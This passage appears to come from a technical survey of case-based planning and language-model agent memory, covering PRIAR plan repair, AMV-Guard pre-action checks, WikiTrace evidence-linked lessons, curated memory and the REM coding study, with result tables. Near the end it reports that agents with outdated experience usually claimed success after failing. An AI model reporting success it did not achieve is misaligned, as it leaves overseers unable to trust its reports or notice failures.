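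If the new problem has an extra goal, PRIAR adds a task to achieve it. If the new problem lacks one of the old goals, or a fact that the old plan brought about is already true, PRIAR removes the steps that served no other purpose. If a step relied on a condition that no action can change, such as an object's type, and that condition no longer holds, PRIAR replaces the step.

In an example from Kambhampati and Hendler, the planner PRIAR reuses a plan for stacking six blocks on a problem with only five objects, one of them a pyramid. The old plan put a block where the pyramid now has to go. PRIAR finds that this step requires a block and replaces that step with one that places a pyramid. It also drops a step for a goal that no longer exists and another for two blocks that are already stacked.

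They compared reuse with planning from scratch in about 80 sets of trials with blocks. Reuse saved between 30% and 98% of the planning time, with an average of 79%. Some of the results:

| Blocks in the old plan | Blocks in the new problem | From scratch | With reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4.0 s | 2.4 s |
| 5 | 8 | 79.3 s | 10.1 s |
| 3 | 12 | 1,758.6 s | 77.1 s |
| 10 | 12 | 1,758.6 s | 21.2 s |

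Reusing even a three-block plan cut PRIAR's planning time on a twelve-block problem by more than 95%. That is much better than Nebel and Koehler's results for SPA in the same kind of domain, and part of the reason may be that reuse was compared with PRIAR's from-scratch planner. That planner handled dead ends by undoing its latest decision first, which Kambhampati and Hendler themselves call very inefficient, so a better one would have left less time to save. They also gave PRIAR the plan to modify, so the trials don't include a search through a large case base.

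Checking the links takes little computation, and the planner can record them as it makes the plan. Filling in the new tasks takes more. If they conflict with the steps that PRIAR kept, the planner has to undo some of those steps and can take longer than if it had planned from scratch.

Like SPA's verification, the check can't detect an outdated action description, such as one for unloading that leaves out the customs hold at airport C. PLANEX has a slight advantage because it checks the world again after unloading. If the robot looks for the parcel and doesn't find it at C, no kernel holds and it calls for a new plan. But if the robot assumes that unloading had its usual effect, it stops and counts the job as done.

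Kambhampati and Hendler also point out that repairing a plan makes sense after a one-time accident, but not when a greasy block keeps slipping from the robot's fingers. Under PLANEX's rule, the robot would likewise retry the step after each slip, because the step's kernel still holds.

### Acting, checking or handing over

A planner that can't list the links between steps because it has no causal model may still be able to estimate how likely an adapted solution is to be right. Cheetham and Price (2004) worked on such estimates in *Measures of Solution Accuracy in Case-Based Reasoning Systems*. The planner can base its estimate on information it already has from retrieval, such as how similar the nearest cases are and whether their solutions agree.

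Suppose a program tests itself on old deliveries whose outcomes it knows, and finds that when the five nearest cases agree on a route, that route succeeds 96% of the time, but when they disagree, the best match succeeds only 70% of the time. A company that needs 90% reliability can let the program act when the cases agree and send the other deliveries to a from-scratch planner or a human dispatcher. The dispatcher can also work with the program instead of taking over completely. Cox and colleagues describe *mixed-initiative* planning, in which people and a case-based planner work on the same plan.

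Estimating confidence this way requires solved problems, and somebody has to repeat the test as the case base changes. The method also fails when conditions change, which is when a reliable estimate matters most. After customs begins to hold parcels, the five nearest deliveries to airport C still agree, so the program reports 96% confidence in a route that no longer works.

Another weakness of a single threshold is that the same doubt matters more for some actions than for others. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers a shipping address from sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably use it to ship some printed documents, but it should confirm the same address before shipping something valuable.

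They treat this as a choice between acting, checking first and declining. Let p be the probability that the memory is wrong and r the probability that a check gives the right answer. If the check confirms the memory, the probability that it is wrong falls to

p⁺ = p(1 − r) / [(1 − p)r + p(1 − r)]

Suppose p is 10% and r is 95%, a check costs 1 unit, and declining to ship costs 10. A confirmed address then has about a 0.6% chance of being wrong. To minimize expected cost, the agent should ship without checking if a mistake would cost less than about 25 units, check first if it would cost between 25 and about 1,520, and decline without checking if it would cost more. Above 1,520, the expected loss from shipping to even a confirmed address is too large for the check to be worthwhile.

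A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. Even when an address is uncertain, confirming it is a waste of effort if the agent would use it regardless of the result.

Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into AMV-Guard, a program that reviews an agent's action before the agent takes it. It lists the facts the action depends on, estimates the chance that each is wrong, and chooses checks by their expected benefit. They tested it on 640 simulated tool-use cases, many with outdated memories, and repeated the test three times.

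| Policy | Harmful actions approved | Cases in which the agent went ahead | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.67% | 100% | 0 |
| Check everything | 23.67% | 62.67% | 1.976 |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 44.17% | 1.219 |

Checking everything still let many harmful actions through, probably because the researchers had designed the test to include some facts that couldn't be checked and some unreliable checks. AMV-Guard avoided these actions by declining. It approved every safe action, but the agent went ahead in fewer than half of the cases, and raw harm, a separate measure, was still 7.03%. AMV-Guard also had training data from the same simulated environment. An agent in an unfamiliar environment would have less reliable estimates of what could be wrong and how much harm a mistake would cause.

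### Lessons with their evidence attached

A language-model agent that receives a one-line lesson is worse off than PRIAR because it has no record of what the lesson depended on. Lee and colleagues examined 355 runs in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three of its runs without memory. The failures came from five memory systems, including their own. Another language model compared each failed run with a successful run of the same task, found where they diverged, and classified the cause.

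| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a lesson that was wrong | 70 |
| It applied a sound lesson outside its scope | 41 |
| It misread or misused a sound, relevant lesson | 45 |
| It followed a sound lesson when memory held a better one | 28 |
| No link to memory | 171 |

The first four causes account for 184 failures, or 52%. In one of these failures, the agent had to look at a vase under a desk lamp in ALFWorld. A rule in memory stated that such tasks end when the object is beside the lit lamp, whether on the table or in the agent's hand. The agent turned on a lamp next to a vase and declared the task finished, but the simulator requires the agent to hold the object. The agent could have learned this from one of the runs the rule was based on. In that run, the lamp was already on and a pencil lay beside it, but the task didn't end until the agent picked up the pencil.

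In another failure, the agent applied a sound lesson to a task it didn't fit. The lesson was to reply by text when a contact asks for information. A later task was to do what a friend had asked in a message about an online order. The task didn't call for a reply, but the agent sent one anyway and failed because of the extra message.

WikiTrace, Lee and colleagues' own system, lets the agent check the evidence behind each lesson. For each past run, it stores the raw trajectory, a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and up to three lessons, all linked together. The agent starts with the full list of lessons and the names of the three most similar past runs. It is told to open a lesson's source if the lesson lacks a detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run, and to look again whenever an action fails.

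Tests of WikiTrace covered household tasks, science experiments, Minecraft crafting, customer service and everyday app tasks. In one comparison, "lessons only," the agent received the same lessons without the source runs or the instruction to consult them.

| Memory | Average score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% (on rerunning) |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 4.5% |

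Wrong or out-of-scope lessons caused 13 of the classified failures with WikiTrace and 26 with lessons only. WikiTrace cost 17% more per task, a modest increase for the improvement.

The source runs helped most when the agent opened one because of a failed action, an unexpected obstacle or a doubt about a lesson. In those cases, it scored 10.4 points higher than on the same tasks with lessons only. The difference was 3.7 points when it opened one as a routine precaution or to fill in a detail. In 43% of the runs where the agent consulted a source, it changed its plan because of what it read.

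It is less clear how much of the benefit came from reading the evidence. WikiTrace also outperformed the lessons-only condition in runs where the agent never opened a source, by 0.6 to 12.4 points, and in those runs the agent reported using fewer lessons. Perhaps the instruction to check made it more selective. The agent also decided when to open a source, so the runs where it did so differed in other ways from the runs where it didn't.

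A lesson can be wrong even if it links to its source. The summary of why a run failed is a language model's interpretation, and when memory contained only lessons from failed runs, WikiTrace reduced regression on the science tasks only from 9.4% to 8.9%. Every lesson also goes into the prompt, so a much larger memory would need a search step, which could miss the relevant lesson. The source run is also as old as the lesson, so it can't show whether conditions have changed since. An agent deciding whether to unload at airport C would open the source run and find that the parcel arrived at once.

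### Harm and chance

No lesson can explain the 9.7% in the table, which Lee and colleagues measured by rerunning the agent without memory. It arises because a majority of three runs is only a rough guide to what an agent can do. Suppose an agent solves a certain task 80% of the time. The chance that it succeeds in at least two of three runs is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

so the task will probably count as solved. The next run still has a 20% chance of failing. If that run happens to include memory, the failure looks like harm.

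Even if three successes out of three are required, the same task passes 51% of the time, and its failure rate afterward is still 20%. This makes it less surprising that 171 of the 355 classified failures had no visible link to memory. Many were probably due to chance. Some may have had a hidden link, since the classifier relied on the agent's actions and written reasoning, and an agent can be influenced by a lesson without mentioning it.

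With lessons only, the regression was 6.5%, compared with 9.7% for the rerun, which suggests that memory made the agent more reliable on those tasks overall, even though particular lessons misled it. Without the rerun for comparison, the 6.5% would suggest that memory spoiled one solvable task in fifteen. Gains should also be compared with the rerun's, because some failed tasks succeed on a second try. WikiTrace's gain was 35 percentage points above the rerun's, compared with 27 for lessons only and between 7 and 14 for the three older methods.

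### Looking at the world before storing a lesson

Detecting that a lesson is out of date requires comparing it with the current environment. *Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak et al., 2026) assigns this check to a second agent, called a *curator*, which works between tasks. After each task, the curator drafts lessons from the run. It then uses read-only tools to inspect the environment and test whether each lesson is correct, how widely it applies and whether older lessons still hold. It writes to memory only after these tests.

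One test had 40 questions about a company database. After the twentieth, the researchers renamed some of the fields without telling the agent. A curator that worked only from past runs kept a record with a field name that no longer existed, but one that could query the database could find the new name. Each figure below is an average of five runs, and pass rates include a 95% interval.

| Memory | Questions passed | Queries per question |
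|---|---|---|
| None | 39% (± 4) | 8.8 |
| All earlier runs in the prompt | 61% (± 11) | 3.0 |
| Curated without checks | 70% (± 16) | 5.6 |
| Curated with checks | 73% (± 5) | 4.7 |

Most of the improvement came from having a memory at all. Checking added three points, which is well within the margin of error, though results with checks varied less from run to run.

The checks also helped before the fields changed. Suresh and colleagues also scored each question from 0 to 1, with a deduction for every query the agent made. Calculated from their running averages, the checked memory's lead was 0.055 per question before the change and 0.075 afterward. So the curator's queries seem to have helped mostly by improving the lessons in general, and only a little by catching outdated ones.

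The curator runs these checks without interrupting the agent's work. With checked memory, the agent's own costs fell from $3.38 to $1.68, excluding what the curator spent. However, if a field's name changes after the curator has finished, the agent receives the old name on its next task.

Read-only tools also limit what the curator can learn. The curator can look up a field name or rerun a query, but it can't unload a parcel to see where it ends up. It might find the customs hold if the hold appears in an airport database. But if unloading is the only way to discover the hold, the curator can't check for it safely, and the system has to rely on past runs alone.

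### Waiting until the agent is in trouble

Even a sound precedent can distract an agent that is already on the right track. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to control when a coding agent sees the details of an earlier run. At the start of a task, the agent receives a document of about 270 tokens describing where the most similar past bug was, what caused it, and how an earlier agent fixed it and tested the fix. The system hides the earlier agent's actual edits until one of the current agent's tests fails, then shows them once and removes them.

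They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 99 bug-fixing tasks, three times with each policy.

| What the agent received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No memory | 24.9% |
| Short document only | 26.9% |
| Document, and the old edits once it began editing | 25.3% |
| Document, and the old edits after a failed test, left in place | 24.9% |
| Document, and the old edits after a failed test, then removed | 27.6% |

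The last row shows the complete method. It also used 17% less computation than the agent without memory, but so did the short document alone. The differences in success are small, and none is statistically significant, including the one between the complete method and no memory (p = 0.22). If the pattern is real, the main lesson may be that old edits seldom help and hiding them most of the time prevents them from doing harm.

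Choosing a relevant precedent did little to help the agent solve more tasks. The researchers also ran the agent once with the complete trajectory that the benchmark identified as related to each task. It solved 24 tasks, compared with 23 in the matching run without memory, and used 70% more computation.

The same memory had different effects on different models. Chen and colleagues tested five models. The three weaker ones solved between one and four more tasks with the short document. The two strongest did worse with every kind of memory, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. They still did worse when given the document for the run that the benchmark had labeled as related, so bad retrieval can't be the whole reason. Each model was run only once, so some of this could be chance. Still, it seems sensible to try a model on a few tasks without memory before adding any.

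This policy needs a reliable sign of failure, as does withholding memory from the web agents until they have failed once. In the scheduling experiments where priority 1 changed from highest to lowest, when agents with outdated experience failed, they usually reported success, so nothing in those runs would have prompted a review.

### Conditions that nobody recorded

Suppose parcels used to pass straight through airport C because a clerk waived an inspection for this airline. The airline never knew, and no trajectory or database records the waiver. After the clerk retires, the next delivery looks exactly like the old ones. The plan's links are all intact, and the source runs support the lesson. More checks of the same kind would raise the planner's confidence without revealing that the waiver is gone.

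AMV-Guard can decline an action when it can't verify an important fact, but only if that fact is on its list. Someone who knows the airport might improve the list by adding a few conditions the planner missed. But nobody can list every circumstance that happened to be favorable, and a planner that had to confirm them all would never send a parcel.

The planner can still limit how much it loses if the precedent is wrong. It could send one ordinary parcel to airport C before a planeload of vaccines, and compare the parcel's arrival time with the old records. This takes longer and assumes that the parcel is handled the same way as the vaccines.
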